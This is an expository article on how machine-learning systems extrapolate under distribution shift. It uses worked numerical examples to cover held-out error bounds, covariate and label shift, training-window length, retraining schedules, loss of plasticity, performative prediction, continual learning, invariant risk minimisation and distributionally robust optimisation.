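# How learned systems should extrapolate when the data keep changing

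## Extrapolation under change, with a worked example

In machine learning, extrapolation is the use of a trained system on data that differ from its training data. Almost every deployed system does some of it. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's messages sorts this year's. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the system is used on, and it often continues for as long as the system runs. An extrapolation policy is the rule, chosen or implicit, by which a system applies what it learned to data unlike its training data.

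### What a held-out test guarantees

A learned predictor is a function that takes an input x (an X-ray, an email) and returns a guess at the correct output y (pneumonia or not, spam or not). A learning method picks this function from a hypothesis class, the set of predictors it may choose from. It scores each candidate by a loss, a number that measures how bad a mistake is. Developers care about the risk, the expected loss on data from a stated source, but computing it would require the entire population of data. As the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, they instead minimise the average loss on the training examples and hope that this comes close to minimising the risk. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The lowest risk that any predictor could reach on a source is its Bayes risk, which may be above zero and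 is one half for guessing a fair coin.

Low training loss proves little, because a flexible predictor can memorise its examples. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and count the errors on those. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the usual guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a classical bound on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its expectation. With m held-out examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

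true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.043. So if a predictor errs on 10% of 1,000 held-out cases, its true error is at most 14.3%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 cases, the limit falls to 11.4%. The formula doesn't depend on the predictor's size or how it learned, but it does require a fresh test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that choosing the best of many models by their score on one test set makes the winning score too optimistic, sometimes substantially.

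The textbook derivation of the formula also assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. Data are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order. Barber (2024) notes in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables* that Hoeffding's bound on a plain average still holds for such data. If the held-out and future cases are pooled and every order is equally probable, the held-out cases are a random sample from the pool, and a large random sample has nearly the same error rate as the rest.

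Exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that shows 1 with probability 0.2 and one that shows 1 with probability 0.8, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Early tosses are evidence about which coin was drawn, so the tosses are dependent, but reordering a sequence of tosses doesn't change its probability. Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, prove that the average of such a sequence converges to the mean of the randomly chosen component, at the same exponential rate as in Hoeffding's inequality. Here the component is the coin, so the average converges to 0.2 or 0.8, not to the overall mean of 0.5. A held-out test works in this setting because the same coin is used during the test and afterwards.

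In deployment, the condition fails whenever something swaps the coin. It can also fail when the source is a stationary process, one whose statistical properties do not change over time, because order may still matter. For example, a rainy day makes rain the next day more likely. The failures are more serious when the source does change. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists demographic change, new policies, new measurement practices and changes in language over time among the causes. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict who will repay.

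### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x), the relation between input and correct output, stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in rain and snow, though what counts as a car has not changed. If the new conditions were rare in training, developers can weight each training example by the probability of its input in the new data divided by its probability in the old. They need only unlabelled inputs from the new period to estimate these weights. If the training distribution could never have produced a snowy picture, the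 weight would have to be infinite and the method fails. The set of inputs that a distribution can produce is called its support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that training data carry no information about the labels of inputs outside the support unless a further assumption links them to the data.

Label shift is the reverse case. P(y), the frequency of each output, changes while P(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which showed the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia is more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The true rate is probably above 5%, since a detector trained when the disease was rare will miss many doubtful cases. Suppose it catches 70% of real cases and raises a false alarm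 for 0.03% of healthy patients, which fits the August figures. Then the January rate π solves 0.7π + 0.0003(1 − π) = 0.05, so π is about 7.1%. The paper's method does this calculation for any number of classes, and it too needs no new labels.

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between input and correct output. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a patient who builds up resistance to a drug, so that a dose that used to work no longer does. Many researchers, including Barboza and colleagues, use the term more broadly for any change in P(x, y). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) separates "real" drift, in which P(y|x) changes, from "virtual" drift, which is another name for covariate shift. The categories also overlap, because label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. During an epidemic, for example, the same cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia. Label shift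 differs in that the change in P(y|x) follows a known formula, so a developer can undo it.

That difference is large in practice. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports tests on classifiers that answer only when sufficiently confident. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, which is a label shift, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, though the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When P(y|x) changed but P(x) did not, reweighting by inputs could not help. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a change of 5% severity, but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

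### What a learner sees after training

How far a system can respond to any of this depends on the evidence it receives after training. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) distinguishes three settings.

A frozen learner (Hanneke's term is "inductive") stops learning after training and applies one fixed predictor. An example is the cat detector in Dive into Deep Learning, which is built into a cat door and never updated. A self-adaptive learner keeps learning from new inputs without being told the correct answers. Test-time adaptation is a current form of this. In *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), a classifier with labelled training data adjusts itself to unlabelled data that may follow another distribution. An online learner also receives the correct answer after each guess, as a forecaster of share prices does when trading closes. Hanneke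 notes that this is a strong requirement because someone has to keep supplying answers indefinitely.

Unlabelled inputs can reveal a change in P(x) but can miss a change in P(y|x) altogether. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in P(y|x) typically requires labels. In the extreme case, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same. A self-adaptive learner, which gets no labels, would not detect the change, while an online learner would make errors on the first morning and detect them from the labels it receives.

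Even a frozen learner has an extrapolation policy. The car detector produces some output for its first snowy picture, even if nobody planned for snow. That output depends on the detector's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one predictor over others that fit the data equally well.

### The alternating coin

*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to show how much the policy matters. The coin shows 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days, independently from day to day, and the task is to predict each day's outcome. The input is the same every day, so it doesn't help predict the outcome. The sequence is not exchangeable, because "1 then 0" on days one and two has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while "0 then 1" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

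Consider three rules.

- **Always guess 0.** This errs whenever the coin shows 1, with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. The average is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 50%. Always guessing 1 does no better.
- **Repeat yesterday's outcome.** This errs when two neighbouring days differ. One of the two is odd and the other even, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.64 = 68%, worse than guessing at random.
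- **Guess 0 on odd days and 1 on even days.** This errs with probability 0.2 on either kind of day, 20% in all. That is the Bayes risk, so no rule can beat it.

If the alternation stops and the coin shows 1 with probability 0.2 every day, always guessing 0 is wrong 20% of the time and becomes the best possible rule. Repetition is wrong when exactly one of two neighbouring days shows a 1, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The alternating rule is still wrong 20% of the time on odd days, but on even days it guesses 1 and is wrong 80% of the time, for an average of 50%.

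Although another rule beats repetition in both cases, repetition is the best of the three when change is slow. If the coin keeps the probability 0.2 for a year, then 0.8 for a year, and so on, repetition errs 32% of the time in either kind of year. Its chance of error rises to 68% on the day of each switch, but one such day a year barely changes the average. The other two rules each average 50%.

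| Rule | Alternates daily | Stays at 0.2 | Switches once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Repeat yesterday's outcome | 68% | 32% | 32% |
| 0 on odd days, 1 on even days | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Each rule assumes a particular kind of change. Always guessing 0 works if the long-run odds favour 0 and stay that way, and repetition works if tomorrow is like today. The alternating rule needs the pattern of change to continue. Held-out testing does not remove the need for these assumptions. While the alternation lasts, the alternating rule's mistakes are independent with probability 0.2 each, so they are exchangeable even though the outcomes are not, and the formula applies. If the rule errs on 200 of 1,000 held-out days, its error is at most 24.3% with 95% confidence. When the alternation stops, the error rises to 50%. The bound was correct for the period tested, but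 the records from that period are equally consistent with the alternation continuing or ending.

After the stop, performance depends on the evidence a learner receives. A frozen learner with the alternating rule stays at 50% indefinitely. So does a self-adaptive one, because its only input never varies. An online learner can detect the stop within a week. Three successive even days that all show 0 have probability 0.2³ = 0.008 if the alternation continues and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it has stopped, a ratio of 64 to 1 in favor of a stop. The online learner also needs a policy for predicting what comes next.

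Researchers have developed five main policies. The simplest is to expect the future to resemble the recent past, by training on the latest data or, most basically, by persistence, which means predicting that the next value will equal the latest one. Invariance methods rely on relations that stay the same. In Zhao's account, they look for features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. Forecasting methods learn how the data change, so they can use different predictors for different future dates, as De Silva and colleagues do with odd and even days. Online methods try to keep up with the best available predictor as answers come in. They are judged by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparison predictor on the same data. Cautious systems abstain on unfamiliar inputs or widen the set of answers they offer, to try to maintain coverage, the share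 of cases in which a stated prediction set contains the true answer.

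## Expecting the future to resemble the recent past

Predicting a repeat of yesterday's outcome worked well for the coin that switched once a year, and developers apply the same idea to larger systems by training on recent data and retraining often. This works as long as the data change slowly compared with how fast new examples arrive, even if the developers don't know why the data are changing or where the change is heading.

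Web text changes fairly gradually. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter language model on each year of three large web-text collections, which together cover 2013 to 2025, and tested each model on the other years. Since some years' text is harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself. The remaining loss was lowest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when models predicted later text, as deployed models always must, than when they predicted earlier text.

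Old records can also describe products and habits that no longer exist. Partly for this reason, the financial technology company Revolut limited the pretraining data for its model to 25 months between 2023 and 2025, as *PRAGMA* (2026) explains.

### How long the window should be

Discarding old data leaves fewer examples to learn from. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the resulting trade-off for a developer who trains on the latest r examples, assuming that examples arrive one per step and are independent of each other.

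Statistical error arises because the r examples are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error for a single predictor. A learning method chooses among many predictors, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. That bound depends on the VC dimension ν of the hypothesis class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but can't give 1 to the lower of two numbers and 0 to the higher. A linear classifier with nine input features has a VC dimension of 10. The statistical error is of order √(ν/r).

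Drift error arises because older examples came from a different source. Let Δ be the most by which any predictor's risk can change in one step. Over r steps the risk can then change by up to rΔ. With all constants set to 1, the two errors add up to

√(ν/r) + rΔ.

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

−½ √ν r^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, which gives r = (ν/4Δ²)^(1/3).

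The 4 comes from setting the constants to 1. In general, the best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3).

Suppose ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, so that a predictor's error rate can change by one percentage point per 100 examples. The best window is then about 630 examples.

| Window r | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
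| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.03 |

With 100 examples, sampling noise dominates. With 10,000, the limit is above 1 and so guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1.

At the best window, the sum is about 1.9 × (νΔ)^(1/3). If the data drift eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the error doubles. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the additional examples are too old. Mazzetto and Upfal cite earlier work proving that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when the only thing known about the change is a bound on the drift per step.

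### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

A developer rarely knows Δ and often can't measure it directly, because each step supplies only one example before the source changes. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm instead tests whether a longer window would help.

The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and repeatedly tries to double it. Before each doubling, it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r by finding the largest difference, over all predictors in the hypothesis class, between a predictor's average losses on the two windows. If sampling noise could explain a difference of that size, it accepts the longer window. Otherwise it stops and returns r.

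This works because doubling the window from r to 2r steps divides the limit on the statistical error by √2, while raising the drift error by at most the true difference between the two windows. The algorithm can estimate that difference from the examples it has. If the difference is too large to be noise alone, the source must have changed substantially within the last 2r steps, and every longer window would include that change.

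For a yes-or-no classifier, the developer can find the largest difference by flipping the labels of the newer r examples, leaving the older r alone, and training one classifier on all of them. If nothing has changed, the flipped labels contradict the old ones, and even the best classifier errs on about half the examples. If the correct answers reversed halfway through, flipping undoes the reversal, and one classifier can fit all the examples. A lower training error therefore means more drift. The method requires the classifier with the lowest possible training error, which is computationally hard to find for many hypothesis classes. Mazzetto and Upfal show that a good approximation also works, but with a weaker guarantee.

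With high probability, the error is within a constant factor of the limit for the best window, even though the algorithm never learns Δ. The constant in the proof is around 20, so the result is more informative about how the error scales than about its size. The practical advantage is clearest when the data do not drift. The algorithm then keeps lengthening the window and its error falls towards zero, whereas a window fixed at 630 examples would keep a statistical error of 0.126 indefinitely.

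This test fails on the alternating coin. The chance of a 1 averages 0.5 over the latest two, four and eight tosses, so the algorithm detects no change. It therefore uses the longest window it can and learns a rule that is wrong half the time. The guarantee still holds, but it includes the largest difference between today's source and any earlier source in the window. Here that difference is 0.6, which makes the guarantee useless. Avoiding this failure requires an explicit model of how the data change.

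### Recent data in language-model training

The formula gives no usable number for large neural networks. With Δ = 0.0001, the lowest achievable limit reaches 1 when the VC dimension ν is about 1,500, and a network with millions of parameters has a far higher VC dimension. Developers of such networks have to test whether recent data are better. Thomas and colleagues did this for three stages of training.

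The first stage was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. At each of several cut-off dates, some models trained on web text from all years up to that date, and others trained on the same amount of text from only the last five years. The five-year models usually predicted the next year's web text and biomedical papers better. On scientific preprints from arXiv, neither choice had a clear advantage.

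The models then underwent continued pretraining, which adapts a model to one field with a smaller amount of text. Each model received another 1.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) from a single year of biomedical papers or preprints. In both fields, text from the current year gave better results than five-year-old text at every cut-off. The newest year was always the best choice for biomedical papers, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for preprints.

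In the last stage, Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to identify the type of programming flaw behind a software vulnerability from a written description. For each number of labelled examples, they drew the examples either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone, then tested the model on the following year. The recent examples gave higher average accuracy in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples, by 2.63 percentage points on average.

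All of these comparisons kept the amount of training data equal, so choosing recent data reduced the drift error without raising the statistical error. This is the right comparison for a developer who is about to pay for new labels, but a developer who already has ten years of labels would have to discard nine years of them to train only on the most recent year, which could raise the statistical error.

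Discarding old data also makes a model worse on old material, which users may still ask about. *TiC-LM* (2025) reports more than 150 experiments on 114 successive collections of web pages, given to the model one at a time. Models that trained only on the newest pages forgot much of what they had learned from earlier ones, and preventing this required mixing in old pages. Thomas and colleagues likewise advise developers to sample old data less often but not to drop it.

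### The delay before a new model takes over

Retraining takes time, and the old model stays in service until the new one is ready. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives the example of a fraud detector whose error rate climbs five percent in an afternoon. Even if the team starts retraining at once, the old detector will meanwhile keep classifying transactions it was not trained on.

In the window formula, a delay of d examples adds at most dΔ to the error. Because dΔ is the same for every r, the delay doesn't change the best window, and no choice of window can remove the extra error. In the example above, a delay of 500 examples raises the limit from 0.19 to 0.24.

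More frequent retraining keeps the model fresher but costs more. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the schedule as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. A simplified calculation shows how the balance works. Suppose the error rate rises by Δ with every example after a retraining, each mistake costs m, and each retraining costs c. A developer who retrains every k examples pays an average of

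c/k + mΔk/2

per example, on top of the cost of the errors that even a fresh model makes. The total is lowest at k = √(2c/mΔ). If a mistake costs $1, retraining costs $50 and Δ is 0.0001, the developer should retrain every 1,000 examples. If the data change four times as fast, the interval halves.

The calculation assumes steady change. A fraud scheme that starts and ends within one afternoon will be over before any retrained model is ready, and training on that afternoon's data may make the model worse. When change is steady, developers can shorten the delay by updating the existing network a little at a time instead of training a new one.

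### Loss of plasticity

Updating the same network for a long time can reduce its ability to learn new material, an effect known as loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because it can happen even when the network remembers the old material.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell.

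At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Later they all began to learn it more slowly. The decline set in after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. Across all the sizes, the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. Extended to a model with a billion parameters, the formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion parameters at about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations well beyond the sizes tested, and the measured slowdown in the larger models was small.

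Neural networks may lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, partly because the data change abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly. In one standard test, a network memorises random labels for a set of images, then repeatedly receives new random labels for the same images. Under abrupt switches, a small network fell from 100% training accuracy to random guessing within 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, with a slight decline after task 35. Blending in steps of 50% helped less.

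They explain this by how far the best parameter settings move when the task changes. A small change moves the best setting a short distance, and ordinary training can follow it. A large change can leave the network in a region from which training reaches only poor solutions. Their proof requires the loss to curve upwards around each best setting, and their experiments used small networks.

Abrupt change can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' three smallest language models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. It took 475 billion tokens of the constant mixture for the 27-million-parameter model to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on the languages in turn. Long training seems to reduce plasticity by itself, and abrupt change seems to make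 the loss worse.

Loss of plasticity is manageable for a developer who relies on recent data, because recent data are most useful when change is slow, and slow change also seems to damage plasticity the least. Starting again from a fresh network restores the ability to learn but requires repeating the whole training run. Other possible remedies include limiting the growth of parameters and resetting units that have become nearly inactive. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured parameter growth, nearly inactive units, and changes in how the models spread their attention over the text, but none of these consistently tracked the decline in plasticity.

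### When the model changes the data

Except in the case of the lender, whose own model caused all its applicants to switch to Oxford shoes, the data so far have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a developer responds to changes caused by the model by repeatedly retraining it.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data once that model is in use. In each round, the developer chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, if

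ε < γ/β.

The three quantities have the following meanings.

- ε is the strength of the feedback. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point, which makes the best parameters easy to locate.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change.

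Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε = 0.1 and β/γ = 5, the distance at least halves each round.

One of their examples can be recast as lending. Suppose 70% of high-risk applicants would default if the lender treated everyone alike. The lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, and the higher interest causes more defaults. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. A lender that predicts 70% will therefore observe 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74% and observes 74.8%, and with further retraining both figures converge to 75%. The prediction then matches the observed default rate, but the lender's interest rates caused five points of that rate.

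A stable model may not have the lowest loss. Suppose low-risk applicants mirror the high-risk ones, with a 30% default rate that falls as their predicted risk falls. The stable model's average squared error is then 0.188. The lender could reduce it to 0.183 by predicting 83% for the high-risk group. This overstates the risk, but it also raises the group's actual default rate to 77%, and outcomes are easier to predict when their rate is further from 50%. A lower prediction error can therefore be worse for the people concerned. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-loss models are close to each other when the feedback is weak and the loss satisfies certain conditions.

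If the feedback is too strong, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Similarly, drivers may fill a road because a route planner announced that it was clear. A model that predicts 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining makes it predict 1, which produces the outcome 0. The predictions alternate forever, and each is as wrong as it can be. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Neural networks generally fail the curvature assumption, so for them the condition describes what helps retraining settle but doesn't prove that it will.

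When the model itself is driving the change, using only the newest data can be a mistake, even if the data are plentiful. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems than using the latest alone, and can converge faster. In the route-planner example, if the developer trains on the average of all outcomes so far, the prediction moves towards one half, which is the best available value.

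### Learning that never stops

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that many deployed reinforcement learning systems shouldn't have separate periods of training and use. These systems learn from numerical rewards for their actions. Developers usually train them, freeze them, and retrain them once their performance has become unacceptable. Performance therefore declines slowly before each retraining and then jumps back up.

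Behdin and colleagues start from the claim that the world is too complex for most systems to represent fully, so no fixed way of acting that a system can reach will be best in every situation. The world also keeps changing after deployment, as the system's own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, the developers' goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. If the system still receives a reliable reward, it can learn from each reward how to act better in the situations it now faces, which a frozen system cannot do. They conclude that the best system under these conditions never stops learning.

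In one illustration, a motor had to swing a simulated pendulum upright while rust built up in the joint. A learner that kept updating continued to swing it upright. Frozen copies of it, saved every 30,000 steps, failed as the friction increased because they had never learned to push hard enough. Without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the continual learner.

They also cite two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle of deployment and data collection in 1.5 to 2 hours. Learning from users' responses allowed it to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft uses continual learning to match drivers with passengers, which brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. These gains show that continual learning can work at scale,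 but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from continuing to learn, since neither figure comes from comparing the system with a frozen copy of itself, as in the pendulum experiment.

Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems can safely stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn. A home robot may receive too little feedback to learn from, and a worn sensor can report false rewards that teach the wrong behaviour. They also answer the objection that periodic retraining is already a form of continual learning. They say people usually decide when retraining happens and what it changes, which limits the system to what those people know.

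The safety objection is harder to answer. Developers can test a fixed system at length before they release it, but one that keeps changing may develop faults after the test. Behdin and colleagues respond that a fixed system also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback system. Their reply shows that freezing a system has risks, but not that continually updating it has fewer.

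The problem is worse when correct answers arrive slowly, because each new version of a model needs its own held-out test on fresh cases. Cursor receives thousands of requests every second, so it collects fresh cases quickly. A lender that waits two years to learn whether a borrower will default cannot test a model this way if it replaces the model every month.

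## Relying on relations that stay the same

Retraining on recent data corrects a predictor after something has changed. Another approach is to build a predictor that needs less correction, by using only relations between input and output that have held under varied conditions. A relation that has held across different places, equipment and seasons is more likely to hold after the next change.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts, so the network can do well by checking whether the landscape is green. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass depends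 on the country. Developers normally shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys this evidence. Invariance methods instead treat data from different places, times or conditions as separate environments.

### Why causes are steadier than effects

The case for invariance rests on causal reasoning. A cause often keeps producing its effect in the same way when other parts of the system change. A relation that runs from an effect back to its cause breaks when something else interferes with the effect.

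One of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples has three quantities, which can stand for rainfall (X₁), the level of a river (Y) and the number of calls to a flood line (X₂), each measured as a deviation from its average:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best prediction of the river level from rainfall alone is Ŷ = X₁ in both. The best prediction from rainfall and calls together is

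Ŷ = X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1),

which puts a weight of 0.91 on calls in the first environment and 0.95 in the second.

Ordinary training will rely on the calls, because in the first environment the mean squared error is 0.91 with both inputs and 10 with rainfall alone. But if the phone line jams and the recorded number of calls stays at its average, the two-input rule's error rises to 18.3, while the rainfall rule's error stays at 10. If a prank pushes X₂ to 1,000, the two-input rule's squared error exceeds 800,000.

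Arjovsky and colleagues consider all changes that preserve the expected value of Y given its direct causes and keep the noise within limits. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk across these changes uses only the direct causes. It may be far from the best predictor in any particular environment, as it is here.

### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

A developer rarely has a diagram of what causes what. In a picture, the inputs are pixels, which don't cause one another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore tries to learn features that behave like causes. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. The aim is a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. If Rₑ is the risk in environment e, the problem is to

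minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w ∈ arg min_v Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e,

where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. A representation that keeps only rainfall meets the condition, because multiplying by 1 is optimal in both environments. One that keeps only the calls fails it, because the best multiplier is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. A representation that discards everything also meets the condition, which is why the method minimises risk as well.

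Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself, fixes w at 1, and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the risk in some environment, the slope there isn't zero, so the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much average accuracy the developer will give up for invariance.

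Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, on the variance of the risks across the m training environments:

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m).

A predictor that relies on a changeable relation will usually do better in some environments than in others. The variance penalty pushes the risks together, if necessary by making the predictor worse where it was doing best. This backfires when one environment is noisier than another. The rainfall rule, which is invariant, has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the penalty counts against it. Krueger and colleagues found that IRM did better in such cases, and that their own method did better when the mix of inputs also differed between environments.

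### The coloured digits

The standard demonstration uses handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Shape therefore predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

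| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Variance-of-risks penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Empirical risk minimisation on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and did much worse on the test than random guessing. Networks trained with either invariance method did nearly as well as one given no colour information.

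A calculation with error rates shows why the variance penalty works. A rule that uses only colour errs 20% and 10% of the time in the two training environments, so its risks sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. A rule that uses only shape errs 25% of the time in both, so its risks sum to 0.5 and have zero variance. The shape rule has the lower score when β is above 80, because 0.3 + 0.0025β then exceeds 0.5.

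If the correlation had not reversed, the invariance methods would have given the developer a less accurate model. Colour remains the better predictor as long as it matches the label more than 75% of the time.

### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) doesn't look for causes. The developer specifies how far the data might move and chooses the predictor that does best under the worst such move:

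min over θ of max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ loss of f_θ ].

Here P is the training distribution, D measures the distance between distributions, and f_θ is the predictor with parameters θ. The radius ρ limits how far Q can be from P. At ρ = 0, Q must equal P, and the method reduces to minimising the ordinary risk.

A larger radius protects against larger shifts but can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose 10% of a car detector's training pictures show snow, and only that share can change. Detector A errs on 5% of clear pictures and 55% of snowy ones, while detector B errs on 14% and 24%. A common choice for D is the chi-squared distance, the average under P of (Q/P − 1)². If the share of snow rises from 0.1 to q, this distance is (q − 0.1)²/0.09.

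| Radius ρ | Largest share of snow | Worst-case error, A | Worst-case error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 18% |

DRO selects detector B once the radius exceeds about 0.17. If the share of snow then stays at 10%, the developer gets an error rate of 15% when 10% was available. In general, for a small enough radius, the worst-case risk under this distance equals the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss. A larger radius therefore favours predictors whose losses vary less, even if their average loss is higher.

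The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. The chi-squared distance only allows Q to reweight inputs that P can already produce, so if the training distribution has no snow, no radius prepares the detector for it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so Q can include slightly altered inputs that never occurred in training.

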